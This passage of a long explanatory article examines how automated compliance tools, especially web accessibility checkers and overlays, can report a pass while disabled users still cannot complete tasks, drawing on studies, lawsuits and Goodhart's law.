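# Automated compliance products that pass the checker but fail the person served

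## What does it mean to pass the checker and fail the person?

Automated compliance products are software that vendors sell to businesses that must follow a rule. The rule may require that disabled customers can use a website, that a payment system keeps card numbers safe, or that an app tells its users what data it collects. A second program, the checker, often tests the result and returns either a pass or a list of errors. Many people treat a pass as evidence that the business complies. Sometimes the product passes but leaves the person served, the person the rule protects, no better off.

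Patrick Perdue, a blind radio enthusiast in New York, used to buy equipment from the Ham Radio Outlet website, navigating by keyboard while software read the pages aloud. Then the store added an accessibility overlay, a third-party script that alters a page in the visitor's browser and that vendors market as making the page accessible. Amanda Morris reported in *For Blind Internet Users, the Fix Can Be Worse Than the Flaws* (New York Times, 2022) that the overlay hid the shopping cart and checkout buttons from Perdue's software, and that he could no longer find the search box or the headings. Morris gave no scan result for the store, so we don't know whether it would have passed an automated test. If it had, the owner would have had a report showing no errors for a site where Perdue couldn't place an order.

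That would be a false pass: a case that the checker passes although the person served still meets the problem.

### Purpose, standard, checker, outcome

Four different things go by the name of compliance, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

For a web shop in the United States, the relevant law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), whose purpose is equal access. NFIB's *Americans with Disabilities Act*, a summary for small-business owners, quotes the requirement that businesses open to the public give disabled customers "full and equal enjoyment" of their goods and services. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that businesses may not offer an accommodation unequal to what other people get. Neither requirement concerns the code of the shop's website.

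The written standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), does concern code. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* explains that version 2.2 has 13 guidelines, each with testable success criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA), and that a page conforms by meeting the criteria. Some criteria need a person to judge them, so a machine can't test them all.

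The standard isn't the law, either. The US Department of Justice published guidance on the ADA and the web in March 2022, but the law firm BCLP pointed out in *DOJ Issues Web Accessibility Guidance* that the guidance lacks the force of regulation and leaves businesses some flexibility. But in *ADA Web Site Compliance Still Not a Thing*, the accessibility consultant Adrian Roselli (2022) found WCAG 2.1 at level AA in each of the settlement agreements the department cited.

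A checker tests for part of the standard. The department's guidance, which Roselli quotes, compares accessibility checkers to spelling and grammar checkers and warns that a "clean" report does not necessarily mean everything is accessible. It adds that a few errors do not necessarily mean there are barriers.

The outcome is whether the customer got the radio. Many blind customers shop with a screen reader, software that speaks a page aloud or sends it to a braille display, and they usually operate it by keyboard. A screen reader works from the page's code, so a button with no label in the code may come across as just "button", even if its purpose is clear on the screen. To learn the outcome, someone has to watch customers try to order or ask them afterwards. A record of what happened, kept separate from the checker's result, is called an outcome measure.

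Payment card security has the same layers. The purpose is to keep thieves away from cardholders' account data, and the written standard is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The checker is a vulnerability scan, in which a program probes a merchant's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), many merchants need a passing scan from an approved vendor at least once every three months, and a pass means that the scan found no vulnerability of medium or high severity. Scanning is one of many requirements, and the Council tells merchants in *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV* that a scan report does not show that they meet any of the others.

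A human makes the final judgement in SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls). A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls that a service company, such as a cloud host, uses to protect the data it handles. Business customers often demand one before they buy. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* notes that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, although some vendors of automation tools promise it within weeks or even hours. The people served are those whose records are in the system, and most of them will never see the report.

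A privacy notice is a public statement of what personal data a product collects, why, and who else receives it. *Privacy information under UK GDPR*, an official guide for businesses, explains that the notice's purpose is to meet people's right to be informed. The written standard, *Article 13* of the UK's data protection regulation, requires a set of items including the company's identity and contact details, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, and the recipients of the data. A program can check that a notice has an entry for each item, but it can't determine from the notice alone whether the entries are true, because that depends on what the product's software does.

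### Who pays whom

The buyer is the business that has to comply, and it pays the vendor. According to the North Bay Business Journal, some overlay vendors charged about $50 to $1,000 a month in 2022, and others charged several hundred dollars or more a year. Where the rule requires an approved scanner or an accountant, the buyer also chooses and pays that party. Some accessibility checkers, though, are free for anyone to run on a public page. The person served pays the buyer for something such as flowers or a radio, and normally has no contract with anyone else involved.

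The online florist BloomsyBox bought a monthly subscription to an overlay from the vendor UserWay in July 2023. In December, a blind customer who could not use the site sued BloomsyBox, which then sued UserWay (LFLegal, *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business*, 2025). Tribeca Skin Care, a New York dermatology practice, makes a similar claim about the vendor accessiBe. It paid $490 a year from August 2022, and in January 2024 it faced a class action over its website with the overlay installed (LFLegal, 2024). Both accounts rest on the buyers' own complaints, and LFLegal is the website of Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who has long opposed overlays. Still, they suggest that the buyer can lose too, by paying for protection it doesn't get.

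### Counting false passes

To see what a pass rate leaves out, suppose 100 web shops install a compliance product. A checker then scans each shop, and one blind shopper tries to place an order at each.

| | Shopper completes the order | Shopper cannot complete it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes the shop | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Checker fails the shop | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

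Of the 100 shops, 90 pass the scan, a pass rate of 90%. The shopper succeeds in 54 of those 90, or 60%, and the other 36 are false passes. Scan results provide only the totals in the right-hand column, not how each row divides, so more scanning can't produce the 60% figure. The 4 shops in the bottom row where the order went through are the opposite error, so a failed scan doesn't prove that anyone was shut out.

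Suppose that before the product arrived, the checker passed only 30 of the shops, and that shoppers completed orders at 24 of those and at 34 of the 70 that failed. The total is then 58 completed orders both before and after, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that the number of passing shops tripled from 30 to 90. A pass has also become weaker evidence that a shopper can complete an order, because the success rate among passing shops has dropped from 80% to 60%.

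### How a pass and an outcome come apart

Checkers can't detect some accessibility problems. An image on a web page can carry alternative text, a short description in the code that a screen reader speaks in place of the picture. HTML5 Accessibility's *a tools errand* (2025), which goes through the WCAG criteria one at a time, reports that automated tools can detect missing alternative text but not whether the text is meaningful, and can detect a caption track but not its quality. In *#UserWay Will Get You Sued* (2021), Roselli ran several checkers on the same page. One of them, WAVE, found no errors, while two others did. WAVE did raise 202 alerts, 111 of them for suspicious alternative text, including an image of accessiBe's widget described as "Picture of UserWay widget". Such alerts prompt a person to look, but a buyer who counts only errors would miss them. W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility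 Evaluation Tools* states that such tools "can not determine accessibility, they can only assist in doing so."

Security scans also miss some weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a penetration test, in which a tester tries to break in, to picking the lock.

A product can also change only what the checker reads. If a scanner reports forty product photos without alternative text, a script can fill in the word "image" for each one. The errors disappear, but a blind shopper still learns nothing about what the photos show. Some checkers flag filler that crude, but a plausible wrong description is much harder for them to catch. Similarly, a generated privacy notice may have an entry for every item in Article 13 while the app keeps sending data to a company the notice doesn't list.

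A passing result can also go out of date. A card-security scan may have to serve for three months, but the PCI Security Standards Council warns that new vulnerabilities are discovered daily. Citing the security firm Qualys, the Council reports that attackers exploited 25% of high-risk vulnerabilities in 2023 on the day of disclosure, and another 50% within 19 days. A shop that passed on 1 March could be open to attack on 2 March and need no new scan until the end of May, so the Council recommends scanning more often. A website's accessibility can also change whenever someone adds a product or redesigns a menu. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) final order against accessiBe barred the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any site WCAG-compliant or keep it compliant over time.

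*Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) describes two kinds of SOC 2 report. In a type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed, meaning that they would meet the criteria if they worked. In a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a set period. The type 2 report is an improvement, but the period it covers has usually ended by the time a customer reads it.

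Finally, the checker may depend on the party being checked. A company that wants a SOC 2 report hires the accountant, defines the scope, chooses between type 1 and type 2, and sets the period. Some vendors of automation tools now also refer their clients to an accountant. This dependence gives the accountant an incentive to be lenient, though it doesn't prove that the judgement is lax. In a study of website privacy seals, Benjamin Edelman (2006) observed that tough rules are unlikely when certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue but not for rejecting applicants.

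In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman took more than 500,000 leading websites and compared those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with those without one. SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically, rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants on average fail to earn certification and that every certified site has to change something first. Both sides' figures can be right, because a certifier may improve every site it admits and still end up with a worse group than average if dubious sites are the most eager to get a seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, argues for roughly this mechanism and blames certifiers for not verifying enough to stop it. However, SiteAdvisor was itself an automated checker,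 had Edelman on its advisory board, and did not apply TRUSTe's privacy standard. The seal therefore looks like a poor guide to one sort of trustworthiness, but the study doesn't show how much of that is due to who paid for the certification.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind much of this predates the web. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern noted that those audits concerned the institution's provision for education more than the education of the students, which is close to the difference between a checker's verdict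 and the outcome for the person served.

It's tempting to read Goodhart's law as a law about cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and three of them need no cheat at all. Write G for the goal, here how well a page works for the person served, and M for the measure, here the checker's score. In their simplest model

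M = G + noise.

Keeping only the pages with a high M selects some with a high G and some whose scores were raised by noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and the noise averages zero, then a page that scores 10 points above average on the checker will on average be only 5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional and hold that it occurs with any imperfect measure.

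Their extremal kind arises when selection pushes cases outside the range in which people first saw the measure and the goal go together. Ordinary websites with fewer errors may well be easier to use, but that is weak evidence about a site that someone has driven to zero errors. The causal kind arises when someone acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. Perhaps sites with few errors used to be easier to use because a careful developer was responsible for both. A script that removes the errors doesn't do the rest of that developer's work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't teach them anything.

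Only the adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims, and even that party may simply be responding to an incentive. A false pass therefore does not prove fraud. A junior developer who types "product photo" forty times because the scanner flagged missing text produces the same page as a vendor who does it knowing the words are useless. To tell the two apart, a court or regulator needs evidence of what each knew and promised.

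## What can an automated accessibility checker see, and what does it miss?

Three free accessibility checkers are widely used. The company Deque develops axe-core, a code library that many other testing tools use. WAVE comes from WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University. Lighthouse is part of Google's Chrome browser and uses a subset of axe-core's rules. All three check a page's code against a list of rules, each for one kind of fault.

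### From page to result

A browser first loads the page, runs its scripts and turns the code into a document tree, a nested record of every heading, image, link and form field. The checker then reads this tree. Because the scripts run first, an overlay can change what the checker reads.

The checker then applies its rules one at a time. According to Deque's *Axe Developer Guide*, an axe-core rule selects the elements it covers, such as all images, and may filter some out. It then runs one or more small tests on each remaining element. The rule also determines whether one success is enough, every test must succeed, or a single detected problem means failure. A form field, for example, can be labeled in several ways, and any one is enough.

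The program sorts its results into four lists: passes, violations, "incomplete" and "inapplicable". The incomplete list holds cases that the program couldn't decide and a person has to review, such as text over a photograph, where the contrast changes from one letter to the next. For inapplicable results, Deque's *Using the Accessibility Results with Java* gives the example of form tests on a page that has no forms.

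These lists leave out any element that no rule selects and anything still hidden on the page. According to Deque's *Axe Javascript Accessibility API*, axe doesn't test inactive menus or modal windows (boxes that open on top of the page), so a tester has to open each one and run the checker again. If a shop's address form opens only after the customer presses "Check out", a scan of the page as it first loads doesn't test that form.

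### How Lighthouse computes a score

Lighthouse condenses its results into a number from 0 to 100. It calls its rules audits and gives each a weight, usually 10, 7 or 3, based on how badly the fault affects users. Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* gives the formula:

score = 100 × (total weight of passed audits) ÷ (total weight of audits that apply)

Suppose only eight audits apply to a simple page. Alternative text for images and labels for form fields carry a weight of 10 each. The page title, the language setting, a valid language code, colour contrast and link names carry 7 each, and heading order carries 3, for a total of 58. If one image has no alternative text, the page loses 10 and scores 48/58, or 83 out of 100. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score* explains that audits give no partial credit, so the page would also score 83 if forty images had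 no alternative text. The score rises to 100 once every image has some text in the right place.

Lighthouse also lists checks to do by hand, but these don't affect the score, so a page can get 100 before anyone has done them.

### A checkout page that passes

Consider three elements from an imaginary shop's checkout page:

```html
<img src="radio.jpg" alt="image">

<label for="f1">Field 1</label>
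<input type="text" id="f1">

<div onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</div>
```

An image may pass an automated check even if its alternative text is only the word "image". Deque University's *Images must have alternate text* advises developers to avoid words like "image" because they aren't useful, but it describes the axe-core rule as requiring only that alternative text exists, so the image would pass. WAVE raises only an alert for such text, as Hack for LA's *Alert* (2026) shows, so the text doesn't add to its error count.

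The form field has a label, "Field 1", and the code ties the label to the field. According to Deque University's *Form elements must have labels*, the rule requires nothing more. The page also advises that the label should make sense to someone listening with a screen reader, but the rule doesn't test for that, so the field should pass too.

"Place order" looks like a button, but in the code it is a `div`, a generic container, with a script that runs when somebody clicks it. The rule for buttons tests only elements that the code marks as buttons, so it skips this one. TetraLogical's *Foundations keyboard accessibility* (2025) describes this as a common fault, in which the Tab key skips the `div` by default and the page fails WCAG criterion 2.1.1, part of the standard's most basic level. The Lighthouse weight table contains no audit for it, and Chrome for Developers (2019) leaves it to a manual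 test in which the developer tabs through the whole page. Some commercial checkers do cover it, and Evinced's *keyboard-accessible* describes one such rule, so automated checking can find the fault even though the common free tools miss it.

If the rest of the page is in order, the shop owner gets a score of 100. A blind shopper who opens the same page hears "image" where the picture of the radio is, and can't confirm that the right model is in the basket. The next text box is called "Field 1", which could be for a name, a postcode or a card number. Pressing Tab after the last field skips "Place order". Screen readers can also move through a page line by line, so the shopper may come across the words "Place order", though nothing identifies them as a button. Some screen readers can then simulate a mouse click, which an experienced user might use to place the order. A sighted customer who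 can only use a keyboard doesn't have that option.

A developer could easily make all three of these mistakes by accident. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, first published in 2019, the web developer Manuel Matuzović started with a simple accessible page and deliberately made it unusable for one group of visitors after another. The page still scored 100 in Lighthouse after he had hidden it from screen readers with a single attribute, disabled the keyboard with a few lines of script, and used style settings to disable the mouse and make the text almost transparent.

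By 2021 Lighthouse had begun to catch two of these tricks, and Matuzović found a way round each. He also tried other checkers, according to Conffab's transcript of a later talk he gave. Axe reported one problem, a missing link for skipping past repeated content. He added a skip link that led nowhere, and axe reported zero errors. WAVE flagged the broken link, so he made the link point to itself, and WAVE reported zero errors as well. At each step he changed only what the checker had flagged. Someone who fixes a real site by working down the list of errors does much the same thing, even if they intend to make the site accessible.

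Matuzović uses these tools almost every day and recommends them, but he objects to people reading the score as a verdict on the site.

### Why estimates of coverage disagree

Researchers and vendors differ on how much an automated checker can find, with figures from about 15% to 80%, mostly because they count different things.

Conventional scanners reliably detect perhaps 15–30% of WCAG success criteria, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, 2026). *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared the reports of six checkers with expert evaluations of the same sites. No tool covered more than half of the success criteria. Completeness, the share of actual violations that a tool found, ranged from 14% to 38%. Some of the tools that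 found more violations also raised more false alarms, and only 66–71% of the violations they reported were real.

In 2017, the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with about 140 deliberate barriers and ran ten checkers on it. The best checker found around 40% of the barriers, and more than a quarter were missed by all ten. Planting the barriers means that the full list is known in advance. But the designers also choose the mix, so a rare barrier can count as much as a very common one.

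Deque's estimate is much higher. In 2021 it reported that automated tests had found 57% of the issues in its own audits, which covered more than 13,000 pages and nearly 300,000 issues on real customers' sites, a far larger sample than the others. Deque also sells testing software, and its documentation of the image rule advertises a paid product that promises to find "up to 80%" of issues, though that product also guides a human tester through questions, so the figure isn't for automation alone. The commercial interest is a reason for care, but the gap is probably due more to Deque counting every instance of a fault, so that one occurring 200 times counts as 200 issues.

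The share of problems a checker finds depends on how they are counted. Suppose an audit of one page finds 90 pieces of text that are too faint, all violations of the same criterion, and one problem under each of nine other criteria. A checker that detects only faint text has found 91% of the instances (90 of 99) but violations of only 10% of the criteria (one of ten). Faint text doesn't affect a blind shopper who listens to the page, so if the other nine problems are the ones that block that shopper, the checker has found none of them.

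Low contrast also accounted for most of the errors that WebAIM (2025) counted in its yearly survey of home pages, at 29.6 of 51 errors per page (58%). Contrast matters a great deal to people with low vision, and a program can measure it well. Because low-contrast errors are so common, they also raise any figure based on the number of error instances.

The studies described so far measure checkers against an expert's list of violations. Power and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story*, instead asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 problems. The success criteria of WCAG 2.0, the version then in force, covered 50.4% of them. The study didn't test any checkers, but even one that caught every violation of WCAG 2.0 would have left about half of these problems unreported. If the best tool in the 2013 comparison caught 38% of the half that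 the standard covers, it would find roughly a fifth of what the users ran into. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different sites and different definitions of a problem, and later versions of WCAG have added criteria. It is still a better guide to what a pass means for the person served than the percentage of criteria or instances a checker catches.

### A million home pages

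WebAIM runs WAVE each year on the home pages of the million most popular websites. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that in 2026 WAVE found at least one WCAG failure on 95.9% of the pages, compared with 94.8% in 2025 and 97.8% in 2019. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1, and shopping sites averaged 71, according to the trade magazine Retail Focus. Six types of error make up 96% of the total: low contrast, missing alternative text, missing form labels, empty links, empty buttons and a missing language setting. These six types have been the same since the survey began.

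Changes in the pages, or in which sites make the list, are more likely than chance to explain the latest rise. Ott suggests that a statistician would call it normal variation, but with a million pages, chance alone would hardly move the figure by a full percentage point.

WebAIM's survey counts as errors only faults that are very likely to be real WCAG failures, so at least 19 in 20 popular home pages fall short of the standard, and the true share is surely higher. The survey is much less informative about the remaining 4.1%, which would have included Matuzović's page had it been popular enough. It also covers only home pages, whereas a purchase succeeds or fails later, in the search results, the basket and the payment form.

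Changes in the error count are harder to interpret than the count itself. WebAIM's *Tolerating inaccessibility* concludes from the 2026 figures that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago. That may well be true, but the figures count errors and don't measure whether disabled visitors succeeded less often. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, because part of the fall could come from filler alternative text. In 2025, 18.5% of the images had no alternative text. Of those that did, 13.4% had text that WebAIM considered questionable or repetitive, such as "image", "blank" or a file name.

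### The case for using checkers

Automated checkers offer low cost, repeatable results and specific failure reports. A study with disabled users takes weeks to arrange and covers a few tasks on one version of a site. Lighthouse is free and built into Chrome, so a developer can run it again after every change. A rule-based checker should give the same result each time it runs on an unchanged page, and it identifies the element at fault.

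Reported failures also usually deserve attention, at least when they come from the more cautious tools. In *A11yLTLNav*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports of several checkers by hand and confirmed 17 of 18 failures reported by axe, but only 34 of 68 reported by WAVE. Part of that gap may come from the review's focus on faults that hinder blind and low-vision people in navigating a site, since the reviewers could have counted a genuine violation of another kind as a false alarm. Still, the 2013 comparison suggests a real trade-off, in which a checker that reports only near-certain failures is right more often but misses more.

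Fixing what a checker finds can help a lot. An empty button is a serious obstacle if it's the one that completes an order, and a developer can often fix it in a minute.

### Checking with language models

Judging whether "image" is a useful description takes some understanding of language, so large language models might extend what a checker can do. Two studies from 2025, which van de Hoef and colleagues summarise, gave promising results. Hinderks and colleagues planted violations in test pages and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, detected 88% of them with tailored prompts, compared with 24% for Lighthouse. López-Gil and Pereira wrote scripts that use language models to test three criteria that a person normally has to check: alternative text, the purpose of links, and passages in another language. The scripts detected 87.2% of the cases.

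van de Hoef and colleagues then tried the idea on two real pages from their own university in Utrecht, which experts had already audited by hand. Their browser extension sent parts of each page to a locally hosted version of Microsoft's Copilot, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The model located 58% of the faulty code on one page and 60% on the other. It did much worse at matching faults to criteria. Precision, the share of its findings that agreed with the audit, was 4.5% on the first page and 2.4% on the second, so a reviewer would have had to read between 22 and 42 findings for each one that matched.

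This lower figure isn't directly comparable to the 88%, which measures how many planted faults the model detected and doesn't account for how often it flagged code that was fine. The university test counted both missed faults and false alarms. Its comparison with the audit may also understate the model's accuracy, because the pages could have changed since the audit and a problem the auditors didn't report may still be real. With only two pages and one model, the result is more a warning about false alarms than an estimate of how good current models are.

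### Checking while moving through the page

Some faults appear only when someone uses the page. To find them, Ge and colleagues built A11yLTLNav, a checker that presses keys at random and records the state of the page before and after each press. It compares the record with rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One rule requires that whenever a key press opens a dialog box, the keyboard focus (the place where the next key press will take effect) moves into the box. In one example from the test, pressing Enter on a button correctly reduced a quantity from two to one, but the focus then moved back to the body of the page, leaving the user with no control selected. Every element involved could be labelled perfectly, and a scan of the page at rest would find nothing wrong.

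The team tried four checkers on 31 websites that an AI coding tool had modelled on real ones. One of the four was an agent, a language model that operated each site through the keyboard and a screen reader's output while trying to complete tasks. A model then examined the log of each attempt for accessibility failures. Two of the authors reviewed every report:

| Checker | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Share correct |
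|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe | 18 | 17 | 1 | 94.4% |
| WAVE | 68 | 34 | 34 | 50.0% |
| Language-model agent | 276 | 158 | 118 | 57.2% |
| A11yLTLNav | 309 | 274 | 35 | 88.7% |

The agent comes closest to what a customer does because it tries to complete a task. Its false alarms often came from misreading its own progress. On a ticket site, for example, it reported that a listing left out the price, although the screen reader would have announced it a few steps later. It also ran into the step limit in 59% of its 516 attempts. When an agent like this fails to buy a ticket, the cause may be the website or the agent, and somebody has to find out which. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better.

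The counts of correct reports aren't directly comparable, because Axe and WAVE checked only the first page of each site, while A11yLTLNav had half an hour to explore. The total number of failures on the 31 sites is also unknown, so the table can't show what share each checker missed. A11yLTLNav's three runs give some idea of how much a single run misses. Together they found 424 confirmed failures, of which the first run found 274, or 65%, so a developer who stopped there would have missed at least a third of the known failures. A11yLTLNav also checks the state of the browser rather than what a screen reader announces, so it can detect that a message is available to the screen reader but not whether the shopper would hear or understand it.

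## What does an accessibility overlay do, and does it help disabled users?

A shop owner can install an accessibility overlay by pasting one line of JavaScript into the site, according to Kubesch's *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, a 2024 talk on two years of thesis research into these products. Each visitor's browser then fetches the vendor's script and runs it along with the shop's own code. A 2022 chart reproduced in Conffab's *The Impact of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2025) shows that such tools are more common on less popular sites, with a peak of 1.3% of sites on desktop.

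Perkins Access' *Accessibility Overlays* distinguishes toolbars that let visitors adjust things like text size and contrast from tools that automatically find and repair faults as the page loads. Many products do both, but the evidence for each is different.

### How the script changes a page

The browser first loads the page as the shop built it. One vendor told customers on the software marketplace AppSumo that the first time its script analyses a page, it waits until the page has fully loaded and the browser is idle, then scans the page, calculates fixes and stores them. On later visits, the vendor says, the script applies the stored fixes within milliseconds.

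The script scans the same document tree as a checker. The vendor on AppSumo says most overlays detect faults solely with axe-core or a similar set of rules, although its own product also analyzes images. If that's right, most overlays can't find what the common checkers miss. An overlay that relied only on axe-core's rules would find nothing to repair on the imaginary checkout page, which passes those rules.

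When the scan finds a gap, the script has to fill it. For an image without alternative text, it can get a description from an image-recognition model. For an unlabelled field, it might use the nearest words on the page. It can also change an element's role, which is what a screen reader takes the element to be. It does this through ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of code attributes that describe parts of a page to assistive technology.

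Suppose a more ambitious overlay runs on the imaginary checkout page and correctly identifies "Place order", a plain `div`, as a button. It might rewrite the element like this:

```html
<div role="button" tabindex="0" onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</div>
```

The Tab key now stops at the element, and a screen reader announces it as a button. But the new role doesn't make a `div` respond to the Enter key. Unless the overlay also adds code for key presses, a sighted customer who can only use a keyboard will reach "Place order", press Enter and get no response. A checker that tests for a name, a role and a place in the tab order would pass the element.

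Last, the script adds a floating button that opens a panel of display settings. Some panels have profiles, such as "blind" or "visually impaired", that switch on several settings at once.

### Why the changes can fail

An overlay doesn't change the shop's own code. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Accessibility Overlay Promises and Pitfalls* concludes that an overlay leaves a website no more accessible than before. That is too strong for a visitor whose browser has run the script, because the screen reader then works from the altered accessibility tree. But it is true of the owner's underlying site, since the old page returns if the owner cancels the subscription or the script fails to run. Roselli's *Overlays Underwhelm at WordPress A11y Day*, a 2022 collection of documented failures, shows one site where a script error stopped accessiBe's widget from starting. It also quotes accessiBe's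 terms at the time, which required the customer's site to follow W3C's code standard with no errors or validation warnings. Valid code isn't the same as accessible code, but a site that meets this requirement is probably not typical of those that need an overlay.

A harder problem is that the script must infer meaning from appearance. Kubesch bought several overlays and added them to a copy of a German music festival's website. One of them turned a bold sentence in the middle of a paragraph into a heading. On the festival's press page, it did the same to the first sentence of a paragraph, the download links and the text of the cookie banner. It also moved two real headings down a level. Many screen reader users navigate a page by jumping from heading to heading, so false headings make it harder for them to get an overview. "If I have one thousand headings, it doesn't really help me," one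 of Kubesch's participants said. A checker can test whether a heading is empty or skips a level, but a bold sentence wrongly tagged as a heading may well pass both tests.

The generated image descriptions had the same weakness. An overlay described a black-and-white drawing of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face". It described a photograph of musicians as "A group of people in a room", without mentioning that they were all holding instruments. A newer image model would probably identify the ear correctly. The description of the musicians is already accurate, but a visitor to a music festival's website learns almost nothing from it. To produce a more useful one, the model would need information about why the picture is on the page.

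Overlays can also conflict with the visitor's own software. A blind visitor normally has a screen reader running already, with familiar shortcuts and a preferred speed, and some overlays add a screen reader mode of their own. In Siteimprove's *A guide to accessibility overlays*, Keith Bundy, a blind consultant who has used screen readers for more than 35 years, objects that an overlay's shortcuts and modes can override the settings a person has chosen. Siteimprove sells competing software, but independent testing found a similar problem. Groves's *The overlay personalization farce*, an analysis of the leading products from late 2021 and early 2022, found three panels with a feature called something like "keyboard navigation", and in all three it broke the behaviour that keyboard users expect.

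The panel itself can also be inaccessible. Roselli reproduces complaints from two lawsuits over online stores. In them, blind shoppers allege that they could not use the panel independently because their screen readers stayed on the page underneath and did not indicate that the panel had opened. Roselli also measured a contrast ratio of 1.2 to 1 between some white text in an accessiBe panel and its background. WCAG requires at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, and at 1 to 1 the text would be invisible. A message on the retailer DSW's website told visitors that their privacy settings were stopping the accessibility mode from staying on, and suggested enabling third-party cookies. In Kubesch's study, an overlay on the German site greeted screen reader users in English.

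### Testing the repairs

For *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025) built two websites with different layouts and planted known accessibility errors in them. They then added three overlays and tested the sites with automated tools and by hand, using a keyboard and a screen reader.

With the overlays, the sites appeared more accessible in automated tests, but manual testing showed that major errors remained. The overlays did best at supplying alternative text and correcting form fields, though Hartman and Gorichanaz found substantial drawbacks in those repairs too. Their fuller account in *Future Imperfect?* (2026) covers tests on various devices and platforms. They report that the overlays corrected some moderate errors that have simple solutions but left numerous severe ones, even on pages that an overlay labeled "100% compliant".

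Those pages are especially awkward false passes because the same vendor supplied both the program that repaired them and the program that checked them. An owner who sees "100% compliant" has little reason to look further.

The split between moderate and severe errors probably reflects how hard they are to fix automatically. A missing description or label affects only one attribute, so a rule can detect it and a script can fill it in. A menu that doesn't work from the keyboard needs new behaviour, and to add it the script would have to determine how the site's own code runs the menu. Kubesch's festival site had a menu that slid in from the right of the screen but came after all the other content in the code, so screen reader users had to go to the bottom of the page to find it. To address this, one overlay kept the keyboard focus inside the open menu, but it also treated the menu as a pop-up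 that closed after a few seconds, and screen reader users' focus sometimes jumped somewhere unexpected.

Say a shop's site has ten faults: eight missing descriptions and labels, a menu that the keyboard can't open, and an order button that doesn't respond to Enter. An overlay fixes the first eight, or 80% of the faults. If the checker's rules cover only those eight, it will now report no faults. A customer who depends on the keyboard still can't place an order.

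Hartman and Gorichanaz chose the mix of faults, as the UK government did in its test of checkers, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of faults an overlay would fix on a typical shop's website. They also tested only three of the products on the market. Manual tests come much closer than scans to measuring whether disabled customers can use a site, because they determine whether a barrier is still there, but they don't measure how many customers would get past it.

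Kubesch's technical test fills part of the gap because it used a festival's website with mistakes the festival had made itself. The site violated 26 WCAG criteria at levels A and AA. Kubesch repeated the automated and manual tests after adding each overlay, without opening its panel, to isolate the automatic repairs. Each overlay brought two criteria into conformance, but one also caused two new failures through heavy use of ARIA. The site still failed 26 criteria with that overlay and 24 with the others, so comparing only the totals would hide both the repairs and the damage that overlay made.

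An overlay doesn't always improve the checker's result, either. Roselli ran three checkers on one page before and after accessiBe's script altered it. Violations rose from 4 to 12 in axe and from 19 to 38 in ARC Toolkit, while WAVE reported none either time. The test covered only one page and an early version of the product, so it doesn't contradict the improvement that Hartman and Gorichanaz saw. Because the checkers differ, a vendor and a critic could scan the same page on the same day and publish conflicting but accurate numbers.

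In 2025 the accessibility specialists Alison Walden and Matt Vitale studied US state government websites, which people have to use. Some of the sites had installed overlays. Walden and Vitale describe the results in the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (2026). The overlays failed to fix common problems, including menus that didn't work with a keyboard or screen reader, unclear link labels, missing or incorrect labels on form fields, and important information available only in inaccessible PDF files. Some of their features also made content harder to read or broke parts of the site.

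An overlay's script changes only the web page, so it can't repair a benefits form that opens as a separate PDF. Walden and Vitale also found that fewer states were using overlays a year later. That could reflect disappointment with the products, but states also have an April 2027 deadline to meet a technical standard for their websites, and the article's publisher has long opposed overlays. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than the tests.

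### What blind and low-vision users report

Technical tests establish which faults remain. Whether people are better off is a separate matter, and Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays*, put it to users. They surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them. The 34 respondents who had used overlay features rated how effective the tools were at making sites accessible:

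| Rating | Respondents | Share of 34 |
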